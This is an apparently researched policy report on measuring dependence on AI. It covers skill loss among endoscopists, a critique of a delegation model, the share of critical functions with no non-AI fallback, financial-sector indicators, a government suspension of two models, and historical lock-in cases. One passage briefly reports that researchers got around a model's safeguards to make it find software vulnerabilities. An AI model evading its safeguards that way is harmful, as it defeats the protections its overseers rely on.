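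Suppose a country would need 10,000 medical secretaries to write up consultations without AI. It has 8,400, and 600 leave every year. If colleges trained 1,000 a year, the number would grow by 400 a year and reach 10,000 in four years. If colleges instead trained only 200 a year for the next five years because hospitals prefer AI, the number would fall to 6,400, and reaching 10,000 would then take nine years at 1,000 trainees a year. The calculation doesn't include AI specialists, even if their number grows from 500 to 5,000 in the meantime.

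The number of people with the older skills can fall even if the number trained in the new technology doesn't grow. A hospital that buys note-writing software may never hire an AI specialist, but it may well stop hiring secretaries.

### Measures for each count

| Measure | What it tracks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Degree programmes and graduates | New profession | Students follow expected jobs, often years late |
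| Licences and certificates | New profession | Many jobs in a new field require neither |
| Practitioners and job postings | New profession | Employers rename existing jobs |
| Trainees who still learn the older method | Older skills | A course may mention the method but give little practice |
| Ages of people who know it | Older skills | Some have not used it for years |
| Performance with the tool withdrawn | Older skills | Results depend on how long ago people stopped using the tool |

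The number of people training in the older method gives the earliest warning that the skill is being lost, and the ages of those who already know it show how soon the loss will matter. If careers last 40 years, ages are evenly spread and nobody new learns the method, a quarter of those who know it will retire within ten years. The share would be half if half of them were already within ten years of retirement.

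American nuclear engineering is a useful check on the first three measures. Universities expanded their programmes while utilities were ordering reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, and the field shrank after the orders stopped. In its surveys, the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education counted fewer than 200 bachelor's degrees a year in the early 2000s and more than 600 by the mid-2010s. The country had about a hundred working reactors at both times, and they supplied about a fifth of its electricity. Graduate numbers alone would have suggested that the technology's hold had weakened and then grown much stronger, although dependence on the reactors had barely changed. Staff for the alternative were never scarce either, because utilities also ran coal and gas plants.

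### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The last measure in the table, performance with the tool withdrawn, requires an experiment or good records. Both exist for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

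The first real-world evidence of skill loss came from a Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced AI in late 2021, and doctors then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

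The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain its result. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou noted that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects detection. The share of male patients also rose, but adenomas are more common in men, so that change should have raised the detection rate.

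The result with AI is another reason for caution. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of 25.3 percent in the 734 examinations that used AI, lower than the doctors' 28.4 percent before they had it. By contrast, a review of 44 randomised trials found that AI raised detection from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it fits Osmani's suspicion that the centres' work had changed in other ways.

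A Norwegian trial followed in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

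| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

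The two studies don't contradict each other as much as they seem to. In Norway, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their earlier odds, but the confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28 percent to about 23 percent. In Poland, the adjusted ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so the intervals overlap. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the group had gained 17 months of experience by then, which could hide a loss. The Norwegian study also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, the kind that AI mostly helps doctors find.

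The two studies also measured different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish figure is closer to what happens in a sudden outage, and the Norwegian one to a planned exit. If both are right, a hospital that gives up AI should expect a period of poorer detection but no permanent loss, and an assessor should count that period as lost service in the reversal cost.

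Other evidence is also mixed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, in which detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and weaker ones did not change. But the study covered one centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classed the Polish result as a signal, which suggests a hypothesis but doesn't establish it. He found no other direct study of skill after exposure to AI, although the Norwegian trial had appeared before his search.

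Budzyń and two colleagues also call their work hypothesis-generating, in a reply to letters about it. One of these letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), describes the change as "skill reallocation". Doctors who rely on AI to spot adenomas may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next, which isn't necessarily bad for patients. That is a fair defence of using AI, but it doesn't make going back to working without AI any easier, because a doctor without AI still has to spot the adenomas.

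### Skills that trainees never gain

The Polish doctors had all learned the work before AI arrived, but doctors who train with AI may never learn to do it unaided. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already has. Never-skilling is harder to notice because there is no earlier performance to compare with. It is also harder to reverse, because people can usually recover a lost skill faster than beginners can learn it.

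The effect of AI on learners seems to depend on what it does for them. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than a control group in later exams without it. The difference disappeared when students used a version that gave hints instead of answers. In a surgical experiment, *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds while AI showed them the path an expert's instrument would take. They did better than the control group in three test sessions without guidance. The students with unrestricted access could have GPT-4 do the exercise, while the surgical trainees still had to make every stitch themselves. This suggests that assessors should ask which steps of a task trainees still perform, not only whether they use AI.

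### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, modelled mathematically how losses of skill might become irreversible. The title comes from ecology, where enriching the food supply of a prey species can destabilise the whole system. In the model, better AI makes the combination of people and AI less stable.

The model follows two quantities between 0 and 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. A third number, K, is the AI's capability, which stays fixed. In each period the two quantities change as follows:

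Change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first line, α sets how fast people learn and β sets how fast they forget. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), learn faster if they already have some skill (H + ε), and slow down as they approach mastery (1 − H). Setting ε = 0.01 lets someone with no skill start learning. In the second line, delegation grows when the AI is better than the person and when other people delegate. The parameter γ sets how strongly people respond to the AI's advantage, and δ sets the strength of social pressure.

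Suppose capability is 0.8 and both α and β are 0.05. If people delegate 10 percent of tasks to the AI, they gain 0.0073 through practice and lose 0.0040 through forgetting, so capability rises. If they delegate half, they gain 0.0041 and lose 0.0200, so it falls. The break-even point is about 17 percent. Above that, falling capability makes the AI look better by comparison, so people delegate more and capability falls faster.

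For any K below 1, the equations have two stable end states: full capability with no delegation, and no capability with full delegation. Which one people reach depends on where they start. Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with random variation.

| AI capability (K) | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

People's capability falls most steeply when K, the AI's capability, is about 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. Changing the model's settings moved the threshold between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. But the simulated people start with an average capability of 0.8, so an AI above that level is better than the average person from the first step. In a version without random variation, in which people start at 0.95 and delegate almost nothing, their capability stays near 1 for every K below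 1. The location of the threshold may therefore depend more on the assumed starting point than on AI.

### How slow is recovery?

Park and colleagues argue that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. Their supplement says that climbing from zero to half capability without AI takes about 2,000 time units, but their own equation gives about 92 with α at 0.05 and ε at 0.01. The 2,000 figure comes from dividing 1 by the initial learning speed (0.05 × 0.01), which ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere they give 77.8, which matches a start from 0.01 instead of zero.

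Losing the skill takes about as long as regaining it. If people delegate everything and forget at a rate of 0.05, capability falls from 0.5 to 0.01 in 78 time units, compared with 92 for recovery. Recovery is therefore not "orders of magnitude slower", contrary to what Park and colleagues write. In the model, people stay trapped because they keep delegating, and the skill comes back once they stop. Real recovery may be harder, since the model doesn't include teachers retiring. The model also has no fixed unit of time, so 92 units is under eight years if a unit is a month and most of a century if it is a year.

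### Which parts of the model rest on data

The data support little more than the idea that unused skills decline. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in four fields from one result each, including the 17 percent gap in the exam experiment and the Polish colonoscopy study. A rate can always be fitted to a single result, so the fit is no evidence that the equations are right. Some of the conversions from results to forgetting rates are also doubtful. The students in the exam experiment were learning new material, so the gap measures what they failed to learn rather than what they forgot. For pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38 percent failure rate on a test of situational awareness as a 38 percent decline in skill.

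Their largest data set contains 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits them well with only three parameters, and scores fell more where internet use was higher. But internet use is a rough measure of how much people delegate mathematics, and the pandemic and changes in teaching may have contributed to the decline. The data also end before schools had to deal with chatbots.

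The threshold, the trap and the effects of policy all come from the model alone. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis, and the policy results need the same caution. They report that doing 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves 92 percent more capability, but capability still falls from 0.8 to 0.305, rather than to 0.159. Keeping it above 0.5 requires doing 40 percent of tasks without AI.

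The model would also make a poor warning system. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI's score on professional tests by an expert's, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. By this measure, AI crossed the threshold in 2023 on the combined tests for medicine, law, coding and general knowledge. But correcting the bar exam score for a disputed grading lowers GPT-4 to 0.83, and the next model would then have been the first to cross. An assessor would learn more by testing the people who have used AI heavily since 2023.

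### Do AI courses replace older training?

Training bodies have begun to teach doctors how to use AI. In 2026 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a curriculum on using it safely and effectively, which also covers doctors' reluctance to trust algorithms. The EU's AI Act has imposed AI literacy duties since February 2025, and van de Sande and colleagues want medical training to cover them.

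Such courses teach people to work with AI, which is a different skill from working without it. They may not protect people from AI's mistakes either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI-literacy programme. Those who received wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the programme helped.

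A new course adds to older training if trainees still get as much unaided practice as before. Suppose trainees used to do 300 colonoscopies without AI, and now do 60 without it and 240 with it, plus a 20-hour course. The programme has grown by 20 hours, but unaided practice has fallen by 80 percent. Pedersen and colleagues cite research that put the number needed for adequate detection at 325 colonoscopies for male patients and 539 for female patients, so 60 would be far too few.

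The assessor therefore needs to know how many unaided procedures each trainee performs, which a training body can take from logbooks, and whether the final examination includes a part without AI. A fixed minimum of unaided work would be good evidence against replacement. Recommendations are weaker evidence. The US aviation regulator has advised airlines since 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, but airlines can still cut that time when it becomes expensive. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) argues from game theory that delegation which makes sense for each person can together produce lock-in unless institutions set common rules. A hospital bears the whole cost of its trainees' practice without AI, but other hospitals can later hire those doctors.

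The most direct test is to compare the unaided performance of people who trained before and after the change, but this takes a lot of data. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that distinguishing detection rates of 30 and 35 percent required 688 examinations in each phase. A hospital that performs 300 unaided colonoscopies a year would need more than two years to collect enough for one phase, so hospitals would have to pool their results to get a warning in time.

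## Measuring how many critical functions have no non-AI fallback

The no-fallback share is the number of critical functions that nobody in an organisation could perform without AI, divided by the total number of critical functions. A function is critical if losing it would soon cause serious harm. The share rises as dependence on AI grows. Assessors have to check what an organisation could keep doing without AI as well as how many of its staff can work without it. A hospital with plenty of such staff may still come to a halt when its software fails, because too few of them are on duty or nobody knows where the paper forms are.

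The denominator includes all critical functions, even those that don't use AI. Suppose an organisation has 50 critical functions. Ten use AI, and five of those have no fallback. A year later, 25 use AI and ten of those have no fallback. Functions with no fallback have fallen from 50 to 40 percent of those that use AI, but risen from 10 to 20 percent of all 50. The second calculation is better because it reflects the organisation's increased dependence on AI.

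### From a list of functions to a tested share

The assessor should list the critical functions before asking about AI, because managers who start from their software tend to forget work that has no dedicated system. The list should show how long people could go without each function. A hospital might manage for four hours without test results reaching the wards, but two weeks without letters to family doctors. The assessor also has to decide how long a period without AI to plan for, since staff who cope for two days by working late may not last three weeks.

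The next step is to find where the organisation uses AI, including inside products it bought for other reasons. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, a legal guide in the National Law Review advised companies to check for more than direct use by employees, because sales platforms, code-management tools and automated agents might also be calling the models, sometimes under another name. *Total Recall*, by the consultancy Forrester, recommends asking suppliers how they choose their models, when they change them and how they will tell customers. An assessor should also ask whether the supplier could deliver its service without AI, and for how long, since even a company that provides human interpreters may need AI to assign them to appointments.

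The assessor then classifies whatever the organisation would use instead.

| Fallback | Works if one model disappears | Works if one supplier disappears | Works without any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same supplier | Yes | No | No |
| Another supplier's model | Yes | Yes | No |
| A downloaded model on the organisation's own computers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conventional software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
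| People | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two rows count as non-AI fallbacks. The last column needs checking because a supplier may have added AI to conventional software since the organisation last used it.

The final step is a drill in which staff perform the function without AI. The fallback passes if it handles the required volume within the tolerated time. To avoid endangering anyone, staff can repeat the previous day's work by hand while the normal system keeps running. Here is an invented result for an organisation with 50 critical functions.

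| | Functions | Share of all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 20 | 40% |
| Have a documented non-AI fallback | 15 | 30% |
| Have a non-AI fallback that passed a drill | 9 | 18% |
| **No non-AI fallback on paper** | 5 | **10%** |
| **No tested non-AI fallback** | 11 | **22%** |

The first row counts every function that uses AI, and the other rows divide those 20 into groups. Six documented fallbacks failed. Perhaps three were too slow, two relied on employees who had left, and one used a program that turned out to contain AI. An assessor who read only the continuity plans would have reported less than half the true share.

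Drills take time, so an assessor will often have incomplete results. If staff had tested ten of the 15 documented fallbacks and four had failed, the share would be at least 18 percent, counting the five functions without a plan and the four whose fallbacks failed. If the five untested fallbacks also failed, it would be 28 percent. Reporting both figures is better than assuming that an untested plan works.

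Drilling functions separately can also understate the share that have no fallback. Suppose the nine successful fallbacks all draw on the same 40 employees, who could run any one of them but only five at once. If AI disappeared across the organisation, four more functions would stop and the share would rise from 22 to 30 percent. The same problem arises between organisations, as with the hospitals that would all be looking for medical secretaries at the same time.

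### Is a non-AI fallback too much to ask?

Because several companies sell capable models, another supplier's model will often be the cheapest protection against ordinary outages, and an organisation may be right to arrange that first. A non-AI fallback also matters, because a second supplier would not help if people decided that AI was too unreliable, too expensive or unlawful for a particular use.

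An assessor can report the share of functions that depend on one supplier separately from the share that depend on AI as such. If 17 of the 20 functions could move to another supplier's model in a drill, only three of the 50, or 6 percent, depend on one supplier. The organisation would have little provider lock-in, even though 22 percent of its functions depended on AI as such.

A failed drill shows that the function could not continue without AI tomorrow, but it does not quite prove lock-in. The organisation might be able to hire and train people within a year, which would still meet a twelve-month limit for reversal. A passed drill does not rule out lock-in either, because staff may keep a function running for a week under conditions that nobody would accept permanently. The assessor should therefore record how long it would take to build a fallback for each function that failed, and how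 long the fallback could last for each one that passed.

Some functions have never existed without AI. A bank that checks every payment for fraud as it happens, for example, may never have had enough staff to do this by hand. For such functions, the drill should test whether people could prevent serious harm, which may require much less than matching what the software does.

### Weighting by harm and volume

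A simple count gives a hospital's emergency calls the same weight as its monthly staffing returns. The assessor can instead weight each function by the harm its loss would cause. Suppose ten of the 50 functions have a weight of 10, another 15 have a weight of 3, and the remaining 25 have a weight of 1, for a total of 170. In both cases below, 11 functions have no tested fallback.

| Functions without a tested fallback | Case A | Case B |
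|---|---|---|
| Weight 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Weight 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Weight 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Unweighted share | 22% | 22% |
| Weighted share | 14% | 36% |

Case B is much more serious, although both cases have the same count. The weights are a matter of judgement, so an organisation should set them before the drills and also publish the unweighted share.

Volume matters mainly for deciding whether a fallback passes. If AI checks 20,000 payments a day and staff can check 3,000, the fallback handles 15 percent of the normal load. That may be enough if the bank needs to check only the 2,500 largest payments immediately and can safely let the others through unchecked, but not if it has to check them all. The plan should state the required volume before the drill.

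### What financial authorities count

Financial regulators have come closest to collecting figures of this kind. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators that national authorities could use. The board, which coordinates those authorities internationally, is mainly concerned that many banks might depend on the same few AI suppliers.

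| Property | What it means | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Failure of the service could seriously impair an institution's survival, critical operations or legal duties | Registers of critical AI services; AI services named in recovery and resolution plans |
| Concentration | Many services depend on one provider or a few | Critical AI services per provider; providers' market shares |
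| Substitutability | Institutions can readily replace the service | Cost and performance of rival AI services; cost and time of switching; number of competing providers |

Two further indicators take systemic importance into account. One counts the systemically important institutions that use outside AI services for critical operations, and the other weights such institutions by their share of the sector's assets. If two banks out of ten use outside AI in this way and together hold 60 percent of all assets, they make up 20 percent by count and 60 percent by assets.

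The substitutability indicators all compare one AI service or supplier with another, and the board suggests that an AI service may be less critical if it is easy to replace. That makes sense for a regulator worried about one supplier's collapse. But a bank with five interchangeable suppliers would do well on substitutability even if it could not check a single payment without AI. To calculate the share of critical functions with no non-AI fallback, a regulator would also need to ask when the bank last performed each function without AI.

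In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board reported that generative AI had "apparently limited use for critical functions", but the finding came from its November 2024 report, so it is weak evidence about 2026. The Board also warned that institutions were exploring new uses and that easy access could speed up adoption.

The surveys it summarises also date mostly from 2024. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers had implemented 33 percent of AI uses in financial services, up from 17 percent in 2022. The three most common model suppliers made up 44 percent of those that firms named, up from 18 percent. Firms rated about 16 percent of the outside implementations as highly material. For uses built on foundation models, the large pre-trained models behind most chatbots, the figure was 12 percent. In Switzerland, more than 90 percent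 of the surveyed institutions that used AI were using generative chatbots, and many smaller ones relied entirely on outside suppliers for their AI. Later work includes an OECD survey of all supervised firms in Italy, carried out for the country's financial authorities in the first half of 2025.

The British figures suggest modest dependence, but nobody can use them to calculate the share of critical functions that have no non-AI fallback. They are percentages of AI uses rather than critical functions, and a firm's twelve highly material uses might serve twelve critical functions or only one. Firms also rated materiality themselves, and a use can be highly material even if staff could easily take over.

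### Why criticality is hard to assess

Early in 2025 the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities asked firms how much AI they bought from outside suppliers, but few tried to assess whether a service was critical, and there was little sign that authorities studied in depth how easily firms could replace it.

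One reason is that the answer depends on how each firm uses AI. The same language model may draft marketing emails at one bank and decide which payments to block at another, and the second bank may have used it only for drafting a year earlier. An authority has to understand the role of AI in each firm's operations, and which models and training data the rest of the sector shares. The board thinks surveys alone may not be enough.

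Banks also differ in how they classify a model they bought and then adapted, with some reporting it as their own and others as a supplier's. Supervisors often have no powers over AI companies, and voluntary surveys may attract an unrepresentative group of firms. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often, which leaves less time to respond.

Outages can supply some of the missing evidence. The board mentions a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price movements and the gap between buying and selling prices. That suggests some investors rely on the tool when they trade. The finding doesn't show that any critical function stopped, but a supervisor could apply the same approach to its own records by checking whether firms processed fewer payments or insurance claims on days when a major AI service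 failed.

### Exit plans and resilience tests

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, already requires much of the paperwork needed for this measurement. Firms must keep a register of their contracts for technology services and have exit strategies for those that support critical or important functions. They must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. They must also test their technology continuity plans at least once a year.

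British rules require banks and many other financial firms to identify the important business services they provide to customers and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption they could accept. Since the end of March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The Bank of England's regulatory arm also expects them to plan for leaving important suppliers, including a sudden exit if a supplier fails.

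An assessor can take the list of functions, the tolerated interruption and some test results straight from these documents. But an exit plan under the EU act can mean moving to another provider or bringing the service in-house, and either replacement may also be AI. The Financial Stability Board notes that developing generative models in-house would be so expensive that institutions often have to choose between an outside model and none at all. For those firms, the realistic exit plan is to switch to another outside model.

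The British approach could reveal which functions lack a non-AI fallback, depending on the scenario tested. A bank that tests the failure of its main AI supplier can pass by switching to another. If the scenario is that no AI model is available for a week, the bank can pass only by using staff or conventional software. A supervisor could ask for that test without a new law, provided it accepted the scenario as plausible. Firms would probably object that it isn't, and they would have a point if the cause were a simultaneous technical failure. It is easier to imagine an order to stop using AI for some purpose after a fault common to many models is discovered.

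### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A government order removed two AI models from the market in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while a small group of trusted partners used Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities.

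Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received a letter ordering it to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

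Customers had little warning. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Instead, it got an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. GitHub (2026) withdrew Fable 5 from its Copilot programming assistant the same day and told users that the other Claude models still worked.

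| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the interruption had lasted 18 days when the controls ended. The legal guide in the National Law Review said that switching to another model "may address continuity needs", but advised companies to check their own policies, promises to customers and industry rules first.

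TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece by a director at a software-support company, claims that many organisations found they had lost a business-critical capability almost overnight. It gives no examples or figures, and the director's company has a commercial interest in such concerns. The claim is also doubtful because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, hardly long enough to rebuild an important function around it, and most customers could presumably return to the model they had used the week before.

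The suspension is good evidence that a government can cut off a particular model within hours. It also tested the first row of the fallback table, and customers seem to have passed easily. But it is no evidence about non-AI fallbacks, since nobody had to work without AI. An organisation could have followed the error message and carried on whether its no-fallback share was zero or 80 percent. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude was slightly more informative, because some staff went back to Excel.

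Anthropic has since built the same kind of fallback into the product. If a new safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This is convenient for users, but organisations find out less often whether they could manage without either model when one smoothly replaces the other.

### How satellite navigation lost its backup

Satellite navigation is an older example of a technology that spread into critical functions while its alternative disappeared. GPS satellites broadcast precise time signals, which receivers use to work out their position. Telephone networks, power grids and stock exchanges also use the time signals, often without their customers knowing.

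The research institute RTI estimated in 2019, in a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that losing GPS would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. A 30-day outage could cost $45 billion if it came during planting season, because farmers steer their machinery by GPS. In Britain, a 2017 study for government bodies estimated that five days without satellite navigation would cost £5.2 billion, and a 2023 update estimated £7.6 billion for seven days. Road transport, shipping, and the emergency and justice services accounted for 88 percent of the 2017 estimate, which is a strong argument for weighting functions by the harm their loss would cause.

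The United States used to have a ground-based alternative to GPS. Loran-C, a network of radio transmitters, had guided ships and aircraft for decades, and in 2008 the Department of Homeland Security chose an improved version, eLoran, as the national backup for GPS. The next administration considered Loran-C obsolete, and the Coast Guard switched off most of it in February 2010. The government expected to save $190 million over five years, which is less than RTI's estimate of the cost of five hours without GPS.

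The comparison makes the closure look worse than it was. Few people still had Loran receivers, so Loran would have prevented only part of the loss, and the country has not had a nationwide GPS outage since. A 30-day outage would cost $30 billion at $1 billion a day. If a backup could have prevented a tenth of that loss, keeping it for $38 million a year would have paid off if the yearly chance of such an outage was above about 1.3 percent. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the chance was that high, and the calculation leaves out the cost of upgrading to eLoran and equipping users.

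Rebuilding a backup for GPS has been slow. In 2018 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if money was available. The department tested eleven technologies and reported in January 2021 that no single one could replace GPS for every use. By then the deadline had passed without a system. Britain had a trial eLoran service until the end of 2015, when neighbouring countries closed transmitters it relied on. In 2025 the British government announced new funding for eLoran.

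The Fable 5 suspension resembled an earlier outage of Europe's Galileo satellite navigation service. Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, and most users noticed nothing because their receivers also picked up GPS. But satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby jammer can drown out GPS and Galileo together. A second satellite system is like a second AI supplier, while Loran, a ground-based radio navigation system, was the equivalent of a fallback without AI.

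The closure of Loran was scheduled and listed in the budget, so anyone could anticipate it, but organisations that adopt AI close their alternatives in private, for example by cancelling the licence for an older program or ending a contract with a typing agency. An assessor can ask when these cancellations happened. A run of them would warn of lost fallbacks before the next drill, and collecting the dates costs far less than running a drill.

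### Who could collect a national figure

No government or statistical office appears to have published the share of critical functions across a whole economy that have no non-AI fallback. The closest regular source, the US Census Bureau's business survey, measures adoption. Every two weeks it asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services and whether they expect to within six months. The Financial Stability Board says the survey is one of the most frequently updated sources available, but that such data rarely show how critical the AI is to a business and that the survey covers the largest financial firms unevenly.

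A statistical office could add a question about which activities a firm would have to stop if it had no AI for a week. That would be cheap, and it would produce a figure based on firms' plans, like the 10 percent in the worked example. Tested figures would have to come from bodies that can order drills, such as financial supervisors and the regulators of electricity, water, health care and transport. A civil-protection agency could combine their results. The Financial Stability Board's members recommended asking a few simple questions, which one authority credited for its very high response rate. Publishing only totals by sector would avoid giving attackers a list of functions that would fail without AI.

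The agency could estimate the share of critical functions with no working non-AI fallback by drilling only a sample. Suppose a country had 10,000 critical functions in the same proportions as the invented organisation, so that 4,000 used AI and 3,000 of those had a documented non-AI fallback. On paper, 10 percent of all critical functions would have no fallback. If the agency drilled a random 100 of the documented fallbacks and 60 passed, it could estimate that about 1,800 of the 3,000 work. That would raise the share without a working fallback to 22 percent, and the true figure would probably lie between 19 and 25 percent.

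## What the signs showed in past infrastructures

Signs of lock-in are easy to find in a technology already known to have become locked in. A fairer test is to pick a date when the outcome was still open, record which signs an assessor could have seen then, and compare them with what happened.

Six cases with different endings make such a test possible. Light-water reactors, chemical pest control and IPv4 (the internet's original address system) all lasted. Governments and companies mostly abandoned the OSI network standards and fast breeder reactors. Railway gauge counts as two cases in the results because the southern United States changed its gauge in 1886, while Australia still has several.

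| Sign | Present at the chosen date if |
|---|---|
| Sunk investment | Owners or sponsors had spent heavily on things with no other use |
| Switching costs | Existing users would have lost a lot of money or service by leaving |
| Standards | A published specification or common practice tied different makers or operators together |
| Official backing | A government required the technology, paid for it or advised people to use it |
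| Trained people | Organisations were training specialists whose skills depended on it |

Nobody at the time counted critical functions without a fallback, so these cases offer no test of the sixth sign.

In this section, a technology is locked in once replacing it would take more than ten years. Bento and Wilson date the dominant design in nuclear power to about 1970. Light-water reactors were locked in by then, because plants already ordered would run for decades. For the other cases, the best evidence of lock-in is an attempt to replace the technology that had still not succeeded ten years later.

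### Reactors in 1955

In 1955 almost no reactors supplied electricity to the public. The American submarine Nautilus had just gone to sea with a light-water reactor, and the US government was funding work on five kinds of civilian reactor. Britain was building gas-cooled reactors at Calder Hall, which opened in 1956. France had also chosen gas cooling. *Political Designs* describes how national politics shaped two French reactors of the period. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

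An assessor would have found three signs of lock-in for light-water reactors. The US Navy had spent heavily on them for submarines, the government was backing the design, and the Navy and its contractors were training people to build and run them. But power companies had nothing to switch from, and the industry had no common standards. Gas-cooled reactors would have shown the same three signs, because Britain and France had also spent public money on them and trained their own engineers.

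*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) traces the dominance of light water reactors largely to the Navy, whose early adoption and heavy development gave the design a head start when a civilian market appeared. General Electric and Westinghouse added to that lead from 1963 by selling complete plants at fixed prices that turned out to be below cost, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect of a technology's owner. Other power companies relied on those prices when they ordered plants in the late 1960s, before anyone had much experience of what a large plant cost.

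These orders were also the first evidence of switching costs, about seven years before lock-in. The detailed American safety rules came too late to be a warning. The main design criteria for water-cooled plants date from 1971 and the emergency-cooling rule from 1974, by which time the design was already dominant.

France gave up gas cooling for light water in 1969, but Britain's first light-water power station, Sizewell B, didn't begin operating until 1995. Canada still uses heavy-water reactors. The signs for gas cooling in 1955 were therefore a fair guide to Britain's reactors for about forty years, but a poor one elsewhere. Cowan's claim that people considered light water inferior to other designs is open to dispute, but the signs don't depend on it.

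### Two railway networks in 1870

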